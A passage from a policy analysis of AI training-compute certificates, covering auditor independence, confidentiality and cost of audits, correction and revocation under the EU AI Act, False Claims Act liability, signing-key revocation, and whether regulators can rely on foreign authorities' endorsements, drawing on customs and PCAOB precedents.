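SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That prevents an outright bribe, but the auditor is still under pressure to keep its client. If it charges D €1 million a year and reports that D's certificate is false, it risks losing every later fee.

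Newsom's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting companies hire them. D could still pay, through a fee to the state, but it couldn't replace an auditor it disliked. The objection is that few people can do this work, and an assigned auditor may know less about large training runs than one D would choose. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to AB 1405, arguing that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them would create distrust. The Chamber's objection is strong for safety audits but weaker for compute, because an auditor can recalculate D's total using the Commission's published guidelines, and a second auditor can repeat the calculation.

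The shortage of experts also means that the same people move between auditors, governments and developers. The Carnegie report discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. An early draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only during the audit. A longer ban would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, though some of the best candidates might refuse to become auditors.

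METR's choice of model raises a separate problem. An auditor will probably need AI to search D's logs, because there are too many to read. If the auditor uses a model that D trained, D has some control over what the auditor finds. The auditor should use another company's model and have people check a random sample of the results.

### Confidentiality and cost

Developers also worry about what auditors will see, such as M's design and its data mixture. Theft of the weights would be more harmful, since a thief could run M without D's permission. As when inspecting the training data, the auditor can limit the exposure by working on D's premises and taking no copies. Under SB 813, cybersecurity lapses are a ground for considering whether to suspend a verifier. The bill also allows verifiers to remove trade secrets from their annual reports if they keep the full version for five years.

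These safeguards can go too far if D decides what to redact, because it could remove the hidden run along with its trade secrets. The November recommendations would therefore give California's regulators the auditors' unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That seems right, since the public doesn't need to know D's data mixture, but the authority relying on the certificate needs to see what its auditor saw.

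The cost of an audit depends mostly on how deep it goes. Recalculating M's compute from logs and invoices might take a small team a few weeks. Replaying 30 of M's 1,000 checkpoint intervals would take 1,000 chips about nine days and cost roughly €430,000 at €2 per chip-hour. That is 3 percent of what the main run cost, and D could afford it. A company that fine-tunes small models could not afford such a replay, but it is also far less likely to be near any threshold. B could start every random audit with the logs and pay for a replay only if they show discrepancies.

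## Correcting, returning and revoking a certificate

Suppose D has been selling M for three months when a random audit finds the ten-day post-training run that D left out. D certified 9×10^24 FLOP, but the true total was 1.2×10^25, so M already belonged in the heavier legal class when D released it. B has to decide separately what to do about the certificate and about M, which customers are already using, because B can cancel the certificate without changing M, or take M off the market without correcting the certificate.

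The EU's AI Act has the closest existing rules for revoking a certificate about training compute. One article covers certificates that independent assessors issue for high-risk AI systems, and another covers measures against general-purpose models. Neither article provides for revoking a developer's own statement about its compute.

### Five ways a certificate can change or end

In a correction, the signer replaces a wrong statement with a right one, and the certificate stays in use. Returning a certificate means handing it back to its issuer for checking or cancellation, as customs officers do with doubtful certificates of origin. Nobody may rely on a suspended certificate, but it can become valid again. A certificate expires on a date fixed in advance. Revocation, which the AI Act calls withdrawal, ends a certificate permanently.

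The table's rules for return come from customs practice, and its rules for suspension, expiry and revocation come from the AI Act. Its rules for correction are a suggestion for a compute certificate.

| | Who decides, and on what proof | Right to be heard | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The developer, from its own records, or an authority that orders it | Needed only if an authority orders it | The true figure applies from the date of issue |
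| Return | The relying authority, at random or on reasonable doubt | The issuing authority replies before the final decision | The certificate stays valid until that decision, but the benefit may stop |
| Suspension | The assessor, on finding that the system no longer meets the requirements | Time to fix the problem, written reasons, an appeal | Apparently from the decision |
| Expiry | Nobody, because the date is enough | None, though the holder can ask for an extension | On the stated date |
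| Revocation | The assessor, on the same finding as for suspension | The same as for suspension | Not stated, but apparently from the decision |

B can return D's certificate to country A only if an authority there issued or endorsed it. If D alone signed it, B can only ask D.

A compute certificate should lapse when D starts another training run on M, not after a set number of years. The number of operations used in M's main run won't change, and the total will grow only if D does more work that counts.

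### Certificates from independent assessors

The European Commission's *Article 44* sets the rules for certificates from notified bodies, the independent assessors that EU governments designate to check some high-risk AI systems. A certificate lasts up to five years for AI covered by EU product law and up to four years for the other high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act. The assessor can extend it after reassessing the system.

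If the assessor finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the assessor sets. The assessor must give reasons, and an appeal must be available.

The article doesn't specify whether a withdrawal applies retroactively from the date of issue. "No longer meets" suggests a system that once complied and then changed, so the withdrawal would take effect from the date of the decision. This wording fits M poorly, because D's compute figure was already wrong when D signed it. A scheme for compute certificates would need an explicit rule for statements that were false when signed.

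Certificates can also be suspended or withdrawn because of a problem with the assessor. When a government suspends, restricts or withdraws an assessor's designation, the assessor has ten days to tell its clients, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*. The government must assess the effect on the certificates the assessor issued and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months. It must also require the assessor to suspend or withdraw certificates. A compute scheme needs a similar rule, because an auditor that missed D's run through carelessness may have missed other runs.

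The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't postpone the section containing Article 44, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general application date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But assessors have little to certify until the requirements apply, so there are probably few certificates, if any, to withdraw.

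### Measures against the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its documentation duties, or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation found. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Here "withdraw" refers to the model, not to a certificate.

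D has to state M's training compute in its technical documentation, so the Commission could apparently use this article to make D correct the figure there. This is probably the closest EU law comes to ordering a correction.

Before asking for any measure, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows that developers also have the procedural rights that the EU's general market surveillance regulation gives companies.

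The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a longer procedure for fines. The Commission sends D its preliminary findings, and D has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. D receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Normally, only D's outside lawyers and technical experts see the full file.

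The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it stops. D's failure to notify is arguably continuing conduct, in which case D couldn't escape a fine by leaving the wrong figure in place for five years.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs an initial finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. An omitted training run would probably not be urgent enough on its own, but it might be if tests showed that M could help someone attack a power grid.

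D might also persuade the Commission to close the case by showing it false logs. The Commission can reopen a case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The 2026 amendments make it easier to prove an omission if D also sells its own AI system built on M, such as a chatbot. For most such systems, the AI Office can now enter D's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order D to keep documents. It can impose daily penalties if D refuses an inspection. These powers concern the AI system, but the Office can use what it finds for the purposes of the AI Act, arguably including a case about M.

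### Liability for a false statement

The penalty for a false statement depends on whom the signer misled. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million for misleading the Commission about a model. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine for misleading a notified body or a national authority in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, which is €200 million for the same company.

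In the United States, the main risk arises when a company sells to the government. The False Claims Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *False claims*, covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, knowingly makes a false record that is material to one, or causes someone else to do either. D could therefore be liable for a false certificate that led an agency to pay the contractor P, even if D never billed the government.

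"Knowingly" here covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, according to the U.S. Code. The government doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud. An ordinary calculation error probably wouldn't make a company liable, but signing a figure without checking any records might.

The false statement must also be material, meaning that it matters to the payment. Mondaq cites the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, under which the test is whether the government would have refused to pay if it had known the truth. The White House budget office has declared compliance with its AI requirements "material to contract eligibility and payment". Mondaq interprets this as an attempt to meet the court's test, but under *Escobar* calling a requirement material doesn't by itself make it material.

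D's omission of the run would probably fail this test, because the federal contract clause on AI concerns foreign influence and where a system was developed, not training compute. A claim would be stronger if D had stated that it trained M from scratch when it had fine-tuned F's model.

Suppose an agency paid for its assistant in 12 monthly invoices, and a court finds that the false statement about the model's origin cost the agency $400,000. The company responsible owes three times that loss, $1.2 million, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 for each false claim, before adjustment for inflation. Mondaq notes that each invoice could be a separate claim, which would add $60,000 to $120,000.

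The U.S. Code (2020) lets a court reduce the damages to double the loss, or $800,000 here, if a company reports its own violation early. The company must give officials everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation, cooperate, and come forward before it knows of an investigation. Employees also have a reason to act quickly, because the Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf. Private individuals brought 1,297 new cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq.

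### Cancelling a signing key

If someone steals a signing key, the organisation that vouches for it, such as the chip's manufacturer, has to cancel it and tell everyone who checks signatures.

The organisation can publish a signed list of cancelled keys, which B downloads periodically and searches whenever it receives a certificate. If B downloads the list once a week, it might accept a stolen key for up to seven days after the cancellation. Alternatively, B can ask the organisation about a key when it receives a certificate. This removes most of the delay, but B has to decide what to do if the server doesn't respond. If B accepts the certificate anyway, a thief can use a cancelled key by blocking the connection. If B refuses, a technical failure can delay every honest developer.

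Revocation can also cut off access to the model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE for developers who send encrypted weights to customers' servers. Each time a customer's server starts the model, it must send signed evidence about its hardware and software to a program called a key broker. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that no one has revoked the signing keys, and that the evidence is fresh. It releases the decryption key only if everything meets the developer's conditions.

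If D used such a system and B required a valid compute certificate as one of the conditions, the broker could refuse the key the next time a customer tried to start M. A server already running M might keep running it until the server restarted. The standard is a developer preview. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. The public test suite uses synthetic evidence, so passing it doesn't show that a particular machine is secure.

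When a key is revoked, B should no longer trust signatures made with it, but the records it signed may still be true. Suppose someone extracts the key from one of the 10,000 chips that trained M. That chip performed about 9×10^20 FLOP of the main run, so losing its record barely changes the total. But if the theft exploited a flaw that all 10,000 chips share, B can no longer rely on any of their signatures, even though the run happened as D described it.

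Records that B received before the theft may still be good evidence, because a thief can't change what B already holds. B needs its own record of when they arrived, since a thief can put any date on a forged certificate. B also needs to know when the theft happened, which may be hard to find out because a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief made it.

B should respond to the omitted run by cancelling the false statement and leaving D's key valid. Nobody stole the key, and D did sign the certificate. Revoking the key would also cast doubt on every accurate certificate D has signed.

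### After the omitted run comes to light

**D.** M's legal class depends on how much compute D used, not on what D certified. D crossed 10^25 FLOP a little over three days into the ten-day run, and its duty to notify began then at the latest. Correcting the certificate therefore creates no new duty for D, but it shows that D has been breaching its duty to notify and should already have started safety evaluations.

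**Customers who relied on the certificate in good faith.** Suppose a hospital uses M through D's service to summarise patient notes. The duties for models with systemic risk fall on the developer, so the hospital broke none of them by believing D. But it would lose the service if the Commission had M withdrawn, and Article 93 has no provision for such customers. The hospital might have a claim against D if D had repeated the compute figure in their contract. Unless M is dangerous, B should stop only new sales and let existing customers keep using M while D does the missing work.

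Discovering that a certificate is false can also put an innocent customer at risk. Suppose D lied about M's origin and P did not know this when it sent its early invoices. Once P learns the truth, it might knowingly make a false claim with its next invoice, and the 30 days for reporting begin. An authority that revokes a certificate should therefore notify everyone it knows is relying on it, and record the date.

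Suppose another company, K, fine-tuned M with 5×10^23 FLOP, added this to D's figure and certified a total of 9.5×10^24. The true total is 1.25×10^25, so K's certificate is false even though K did its own part correctly. Under Article 44, a supplement to a certificate stays valid only while the original certificate is valid. A similar rule would automatically end K's certificate along with D's. Suspending K's certificate until K corrects the figure would be fairer.

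The correction also raises the threshold, one third of M's training compute, above which a company that modifies M has duties of its own. The threshold was 3×10^24 FLOP under D's original figure and is 4×10^24 under the corrected one. A company that used 3.5×10^24 FLOP to modify M may therefore have spent months meeting duties it never had. Every certificate for a derived model should identify the certificate of its base model, so that an authority can find all the figures that depend on a false one.

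**Copies of open weights.** If D published M's weights, the Commission can ask for a recall, but D can't carry it out. D can delete its own download page and ask other websites to remove their copies. People who have already downloaded M can keep running it, and a key broker can't stop them because their copies aren't encrypted.

B can publish the hash of M's weights with a notice that it has revoked the certificate, so that anyone with an exact copy can check whether the notice applies to it. The hash won't match modified copies, such as those converted to a smaller number format. D should therefore still carry out the overdue safety evaluations and publish the main results, which people running those copies can use even if B can't reach them.

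### Honest error and fraud

M is equally capable whether D forgot the run or hid it, so D should face the same safety duties in both cases. D's intent should affect only the penalty, how B treats the rest of D's certificate, and whether the certificate stays valid.

D's records will often show whether the error was honest. An honest D might have listed the post-training run but forgotten to count the discarded samples. An auditor could find this mistake by repeating D's calculation. B should then let D correct the figure and keep the certificate. D might still face a fine for negligence, because the Commission's guidelines explicitly cover this case.

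If the run is missing from the certificate and someone has deleted its entries from the scheduler's log, fraud is much more likely. B should then revoke the certificate for D from the date of issue, so that D can't claim it was properly certified for the three months it was selling M. For customers and companies like K, the revocation should take effect only when they receive notice, because they had no way to know about the run.

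Fraud also casts doubt on statements the audit didn't test. Much of B's evidence for the list of datasets and for the claim that D trained M from scratch came from D. B should suspend those parts of the certificate until it has checked them independently, and it should also audit D's other models. B has much less reason to do either after an honest counting error.

Some cases will fall between these two. One of D's teams may have carried out the run without telling the staff who wrote the certificate, and D may have lost the logs in a routine deletion. B would do better to suspend the certificate as soon as it finds a large run that D can't account for, and give D a few weeks to explain, because proving intent could take years, and D could go on using a false certificate in the meantime. If D produces records that support a corrected total, B can reinstate the certificate with the new figure.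 Otherwise, B can revoke it without proving fraud and leave the question of intent to the proceedings over a fine.

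## Relying on authorities in other jurisdictions

Most of the checks and penalties described so far assume that B can obtain D's records. But D, its staff and its 10,000 chips are in country A. Suppose A has its own AI authority, which examined D's logs and endorsed the certificate. B has to decide whether to accept that endorsement or check M itself.

### The argument for accepting A's word

Checking M again in every country would be wasteful. If twenty countries each spent about €430,000 replaying 30 of M's checkpoint intervals, they would spend €8.6 million in total and all learn much the same thing. D would also have to show its data and weights to twenty sets of inspectors. If each set had a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent.

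B can reasonably rely on A if four things are true:

1. A has the legal power to get D's records.
2. A's staff know how to check them.
3. A has no reason to shield D.
4. B would find out if A's checks were failing.

If a foreign authority lacks the access or skill to check a developer's certificate, its endorsement adds almost nothing to the developer's own statement. If it wants to shield the developer, the endorsement may be deliberately wrong. The relying authority's ability to detect failures reduces some of these doubts, because a foreign authority that expects its failures to be caught has a reason to be careful.

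### Records held in other countries

The best reason to rely on A is that A can order a company on its territory to open its files, and B usually can't. Erben and colleagues place roughly 75 percent of data centres outside Europe. For those, the EU would have to enforce its own law abroad or get help from countries such as the United States. The 75 percent is a share of data centres rather than AI chips, so the share of suitable computing power outside Europe could be higher or lower.

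B can itself demand the records from D as a condition of selling M there. D's cloud company can ignore such a demand if it does no business in B. Large countries have more options. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, lets American criminal investigators order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over customer records that it stores abroad. A country without a big cloud company of its own would gain little from a similar law.

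Trade agreements can limit access too. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement stops governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software, with an exception for regulators that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. A for-cause audit clearly fits that exception, but D could argue that a random audit doesn't. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution on trade policy, calls for the EU's digital trade agreements to preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act.

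A's own powers apply only within its borders. If D rented chips in country E for the hidden post-training run, A is no more able than B to see the invoices. B should therefore ask where each run took place and rely on A only for the runs in A.

### A's skill and A's interests

Many governments have set up AI offices faster than they have learned to check developers' claims. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements on indicators such as data governance and supply chain security.

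These results come from published arrangements, so they can't show whether a country's engineers could recalculate M's compute. Some contributors to the assessment also work for AI developers, including Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. Still, the gap the assessment describes is the one that matters most to B, since an AI office with a large budget may employ nobody who can read a scheduler log.

Suppose that A's authority is skilled, but A has invested €1 billion of public money in D. An official who reported the hidden run would damage the government's investment. B can estimate how much this conflict of interest reduces the value of A's endorsement. Suppose B believes that 10 percent of certificates like D's are false and that A's checks would expose half of the false ones.

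| What A does with the false certificates it finds | Share of endorsed certificates that are false |
|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | About 5 percent |
| Rejects half and endorses the rest | About 8 percent |
| Endorses all of them | 10 percent |

In the last case, A's endorsement gives B no information. B shouldn't treat any endorsement as proof, because even an honest A's checks miss half of the false certificates and so only halve the risk.

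If A rejects D's certificate, the subsidy makes that finding more credible. A has put €1 billion into D and has no obvious reason to invent a fault, so B can accept a rejection with much less checking than an approval.

B can also recheck a sample of the certificates A endorses. Suppose A endorses 50 a year, 10 percent of them are false, and B rechecks five at random with a method that exposes half of the false ones. B then has a 23 percent chance of finding a false certificate in the first year and a 72 percent chance within five years. Detection would be slow, but A's officials would know that B was rechecking their endorsements. B would need access to D's records for the rechecks, so it should arrange that access with A before accepting any endorsements.

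If A is B's strategic rival, A may refuse the rechecks and may even want B to underestimate what A's developers can do. B then has no reliable way to detect failure and little reason to assume good faith. Evidence of A's skill can't make up for either problem.

### When the importing country must accept the answer

Customs authorities have argued for decades over how far they must accept each other's statements, and the European Court of Justice has settled several of these disputes. *Les Rapides Savoyards v Directeur des Douanes et Droits Indirects* (1984) concerned ballpoint pens that a French wholesaler imported from Switzerland in 1977. According to the *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Sir Gordon Slynn* (1984), the pens' ink cartridges came from the United States. The parties argued over the pens' customs value and the exchange rate, both of which can decide whether a product qualifies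 for a lower duty.

Under that case, the exporting country's authorities establish origin because they are best placed to check the facts directly. The importing country has to accept their lawful decisions for the system to work. The European Court of Justice repeated this in *Firma Brita GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Hafen* (2010), adding that the importing country may not unilaterally declare an approved exporter's statement invalid, and that the result of a later check generally binds the importing country.

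But Brita, the German importer, lost its case. It had bought drink-makers and syrups from an Israeli company whose factory was in the West Bank, and claimed the lower duty the EU grants to Israeli goods. German customs asked the Israeli authorities to check the origin. The Israeli authorities replied that the goods came from an area under Israeli customs responsibility. German customs then asked whether the factory was in an occupied settlement, and got no answer. It refused the lower duty and demanded €19,155.46 in duty.

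The court found that the Israeli reply didn't contain enough information to establish where the goods came from, so the reply didn't bind Germany. The Israeli officials had answered according to their own view of which territory the agreement covered, so their answer wasn't necessarily false. The EU, however, held that the agreement did not cover the West Bank.

An AI authority could easily give B an answer like that. Suppose A's law leaves out the operations used to generate training examples, which the European Commission's guidelines count. D includes the post-training run and certifies 9.7×10^24 FLOP. A checks the logs carefully, finds them complete, and confirms the figure. The total under the Commission's rule is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so B would put M in the wrong legal class if it relied on A's answer. A had access and skill and wasn't shielding D, and a recheck by B under A's rule would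 find no mistake.

B therefore has to add a fifth condition to the four above, which is that A and B are answering the same question. The two countries could adopt one counting rule, but that may take years. Meanwhile, A can report the facts each country needs to calculate its own total.

| Claim | An answer B can't use | An answer B can use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | "D complies with our compute rules" | Every run, with its chips, hours, trained tokens and generated tokens, and the logs A inspected |
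| Training data | "D obtained its data lawfully" | How many passages A sampled from the shards, and how many matched no listed dataset |
| Model origin | "M is a product of A" | Where each run took place, and which published models A compared with M |

This division leaves A to establish the facts, which it can see, and B to interpret B's own law.

The Brita case also shows why it matters which authority answers. The court held that only the authority responsible for the territory can issue valid proof, and that this is more than a formality, even though the EU had a separate agreement with the Palestinian authorities that offered similar duty-free treatment. By the same reasoning, B shouldn't accept A's endorsement of a training run in E just because E's authority would probably have reached the same conclusion.

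### Inspecting together

Authorities in two jurisdictions can also investigate together. In the European Court of Justice's *Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Hafen v Afasia Knits Deutschland GmbH* (2011), a German company had imported textiles with certificates of Jamaican origin. In March 2005 the EU's anti-fraud office went to Jamaica at its government's invitation. It found no documents in the exporter's workshops, so it compared Jamaican export records with data from Chinese customs. Most of the textiles couldn't have been made in Jamaica. They were Chinese products, or the exporter had assembled them from finished Chinese parts.

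EU officials had done most of the work and wrote the report on the European Commission's headed paper. A senior Jamaican official also signed it. The court held that the findings bound the importing country if Jamaica had clearly endorsed them in writing. Because Jamaica had invited the investigators, they hadn't interfered with its sovereignty. Schroembges and Wenzlaff describe an earlier case in which Portugal asked Greenland to check four certificates jointly with the Commission.

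This method would suit A if it has legal powers but few experts. A would order D to open its files, and B's engineers would do most of the checking in A's presence. A and B would then both sign the findings. A third country could supply evidence, as China did on the textiles. If D rented chips in E, E's cloud company could confirm the dates. But a joint inspection requires an invitation, and a government that subsidises D may never send one.

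The importer in the Jamaican case argued unsuccessfully that a hurricane had destroyed the evidence and that some of the textiles might have been Jamaican. If a check can't confirm the stated origin of goods, their origin counts as unknown and they lose the lower duty. B could apply the same rule if D says it lost its logs.

The court also had to decide who pays when an authority endorses a false certificate. Under the EU rules that then applied, an importer was excused from the unpaid duty only if the foreign authority had made the mistake itself, the importer couldn't reasonably have noticed it, and the importer had followed the customs rules. If the exporter had deceived the authority, the importer normally had to pay. A similar rule would be harsh on K, the company that fine-tuned M and relied on D's figure, because K would lose its protection if D deceived A. But it would at least give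 K a reason to ask D for more evidence than A's endorsement.

### A regulator that insisted on looking for itself

The United States dealt with foreign auditors very differently. Many Chinese companies sell shares on American stock exchanges, and accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US, wanted to see those firms' working papers. Chinese authorities prevented this for more than a decade, arguing in part that the papers might contain state secrets.

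Under rules it adopted in 2004, the board can rely on a foreign regulator's inspections to a degree that depends on how independent and rigorous that regulator's system is. For China, however, it insisted on having full access itself.

Congress gave the board leverage in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the board couldn't fully inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the Act would ban the company's shares from trading in the US. Congress later cut the period to two years. In December 2021 the board formally determined that it couldn't inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.

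Under an agreement the two sides signed in August 2022, the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors could see complete, unredacted working papers and interview the auditors' staff directly. Inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board withdrew its earlier determination. In May 2023 it reported that in seven of the eight audits it had examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. First inspections in other countries have also found many faults, so this doesn't show that Chinese firms were unusually bad. But nobody in Washington could have learned of the faults from Chinese assurances alone.

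An AI authority could adopt all three terms. The first matters most across a border, because A can't steer B towards clean runs if B chooses which runs to examine. Unredacted logs and staff interviews would be as useful to B as they are in a domestic audit.

The leverage is harder to copy. The US could threaten to shut companies out of the world's largest stock market, but if B accounts for only 1 percent of D's sales, D may prefer to leave. Even under the American threat, five large Chinese state-owned companies announced in August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If the same happened with AI, the developers with the most to hide would be the most likely to withdraw, and their models might still reach B as downloaded weights.

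### Arrangements that could carry over to AI

Some legal and technical arrangements could let B rely on checks made in A without trusting A's government completely.

The closest provision in existing law to such an arrangement is Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, which lets an assessment body in a non-EU country do the work of a notified body. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the requirements for European assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU would therefore rely on a named organisation that it has examined, rather than on everything a foreign government approves.

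Article 39 wouldn't help D, though, because notified bodies assess high-risk systems, while the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models like M. No independent assessor has a formal role in confirming M's compute, so a foreign assessor has no role to take over. If the EU created such a role, Article 39 would be a sensible template.

In an accreditation network, national accreditation bodies examine testing laboratories and certifiers, and also examine one another. Members of an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up in 2000 agreed to treat each other's accredited laboratories as equally reliable. Governments don't have to accept the laboratories' results, but many do, because repeating the tests would cost more.

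Laboratories in such networks take proficiency tests, in which several measure the same sample and compare results. AI authorities could run similar tests cheaply. They could create artificial training records with a known total, delete one run from the scheduler's log but leave it in the electricity readings, and send the records to auditors in every country. An auditor that reports the wrong total or misses the deleted run needs more training before B relies on it.

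Accreditation shows that an auditor can do the work, but not that the auditor did it honestly on M. Existing AI certification, such as certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, assesses how a company manages AI. A company with a good procedure for recording compute could pass even if it left a training run out of the record.

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed certifying whole countries in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify a country if its rules for AI developers met a common standard and it enforced them. The country would remain responsible for its own companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries. The proposal draws on existing bodies, such as the one that audits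 how governments oversee airline safety.

Certifying countries would spare B from having to judge A by itself and give A a strong commercial reason to regulate D properly. But if A lost its certificate for shielding D, every honest developer in A would lose its export markets too. An international body would therefore hesitate to decertify a large economy, and A would know it. B would also learn nothing about D's hidden run from A's certificate, so it would still want to recheck individual models.

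| Arrangement | Whom B has to trust | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 39 of the AI Act | An assessor in A that meets EU requirements | Law, but only for high-risk systems |
| Accreditation network | Accreditation bodies that examine one another | In use for laboratories and management standards; apparently not for training compute |
| Certified countries | An international organisation's judgement of A | Proposal |
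| Joint inspection | Its own inspectors, once A lets them in | Used in customs; apparently not for compute certificates |
| Signed hardware records | The chip maker, and whoever guards the chips | Prototypes and proposals |

### Evidence that doesn't depend on A

Signed hardware records are most attractive when A is a rival, because B can check a workload certificate's signature without A's help and doesn't have to believe A's findings. But the chips would still be in A, so B's inspectors would need A's permission to check them for tampering.

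In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine what rival states could verify about each other. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces use AI for secret work. They still conclude that, with about five years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, though they can't today.

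In one of their schemes, countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre whose equipment and software both sides have checked. In that separate data centre, a program both sides had approved could examine D's records and release only the answer B needs, such as whether M's total was below 10^25 FLOP. D would not have to show B its data mixture or trust B's inspectors with the weights.

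They are less hopeful about agreements on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which governments would be reluctant to open to inspection. In M's case, the separate data centre would make it safer to examine the records D hands over, but those records would not include a run that D never recorded.

### What governments have agreed so far

As of December 2026, no jurisdictions appear to have agreed to accept each other's certificates about training compute, training data or model origin. Few governments collect such statements, so there is little to recognise yet.

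Governments and experts are mostly discussing the groundwork for relying on foreign authorities. In a resolution, the European Parliament calls for every future digital trade agreement to include provisions on regulatory cooperation on AI, to help the parties understand each other's rules. It also suggests that like-minded countries invest together in computing and testing facilities, and proposes a World Trade Organization working group on AI. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, and understanding another country's rules falls well short of accepting its certificates. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries coordinate their safety evaluations to produce comparable evidence, which they would need before they could recognise each other's evaluations.

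*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) sets out a longer plan for regulatory interoperability, which it defines as intentional overlap and consistency between countries' rules. Governments would build verification systems in the third and fourth years and reach cross-border integration between the third and fifth. A government that started at publication in November 2025 would reach that integration between late 2028 and late 2030. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from facing fewer separate checks, although the researchers declare no conflict of interest.

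For the next few years, B will probably have to decide for itself whether to accept each foreign endorsement. The customs judgments suggest a workable default: B can presume that A's findings of fact are correct for runs that took place in A, provided A shows B the evidence and lets B recheck a sample. B should keep the final decision on M's legal class. B would give a weaker presumption to a government that subsidises its developers, and none to one that refuses rechecks.

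### The objection from sovereignty

A and B can both object to reliance on grounds of sovereignty. A may object to foreign officials reading a domestic company's files, particularly if the company also works for A's armed forces. Inspection by invitation, as in the Jamaican case, partly meets this objection because it doesn't override anyone's authority. But an invitation made under threat of losing a market isn't entirely voluntary, as China could have argued in 2022. A can protect itself better by limiting what leaves the country. B's inspectors could read the logs on A's premises and take home only the totals.

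B may object that its citizens elected its government to decide which AI models are safe to sell, and that a binding endorsement would hand that decision to officials in A. This objection is convincing if B must accept A's legal conclusion. But B gives up very little if A establishes only how many chips ran for how long, and B keeps the right to reject an incomplete answer. B already relies on facts supplied from abroad when it reads an imported product's data sheet.

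### Choosing the most lenient authority

Forum shopping means choosing the authority with the weakest checks. Suppose B accepts endorsements from ten countries, each of which checks every certificate before endorsing it. Nine of them would each expose half of the false certificates, and the tenth would expose only one in twenty. D gains €60 million from a false certificate and faces a fine of €600 million if an authority exposes it. In any of the nine strict countries the expected fine is €300 million, which is more than D would gain by lying. In the tenth it is only €30 million, so lying is profitable on average. If D can choose which country endorses its certificate, B's protection is only as good as the checks of the weakest authority it recognises.

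Faveri and colleagues list preventing this as one purpose of making countries' rules more alike. That would help with differences in the law, such as whether generated data counts, but not if a country has identical rules and too few inspectors.

B could accept an endorsement only from the country where the training took place, as customs authorities accept proof of origin only from the authority responsible for the territory. D could then no longer choose an authority by setting up a letterbox subsidiary, but it could still move the training. M's main run cost about €14 million in chip time. If renting chips in the lenient country cost 10 percent more, D would pay an extra €1.4 million to protect a gain of €60 million.

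So B also has to track where certificates come from. If one small country suddenly starts endorsing a third of the models near the compute threshold, B should recheck most of them, even if the two countries have agreed to trust each other's endorsements. B should also publish how many of each country's endorsements failed a recheck, so that other relying authorities know which countries' endorsements to check and honest developers have a reason to avoid the country with the worst record.
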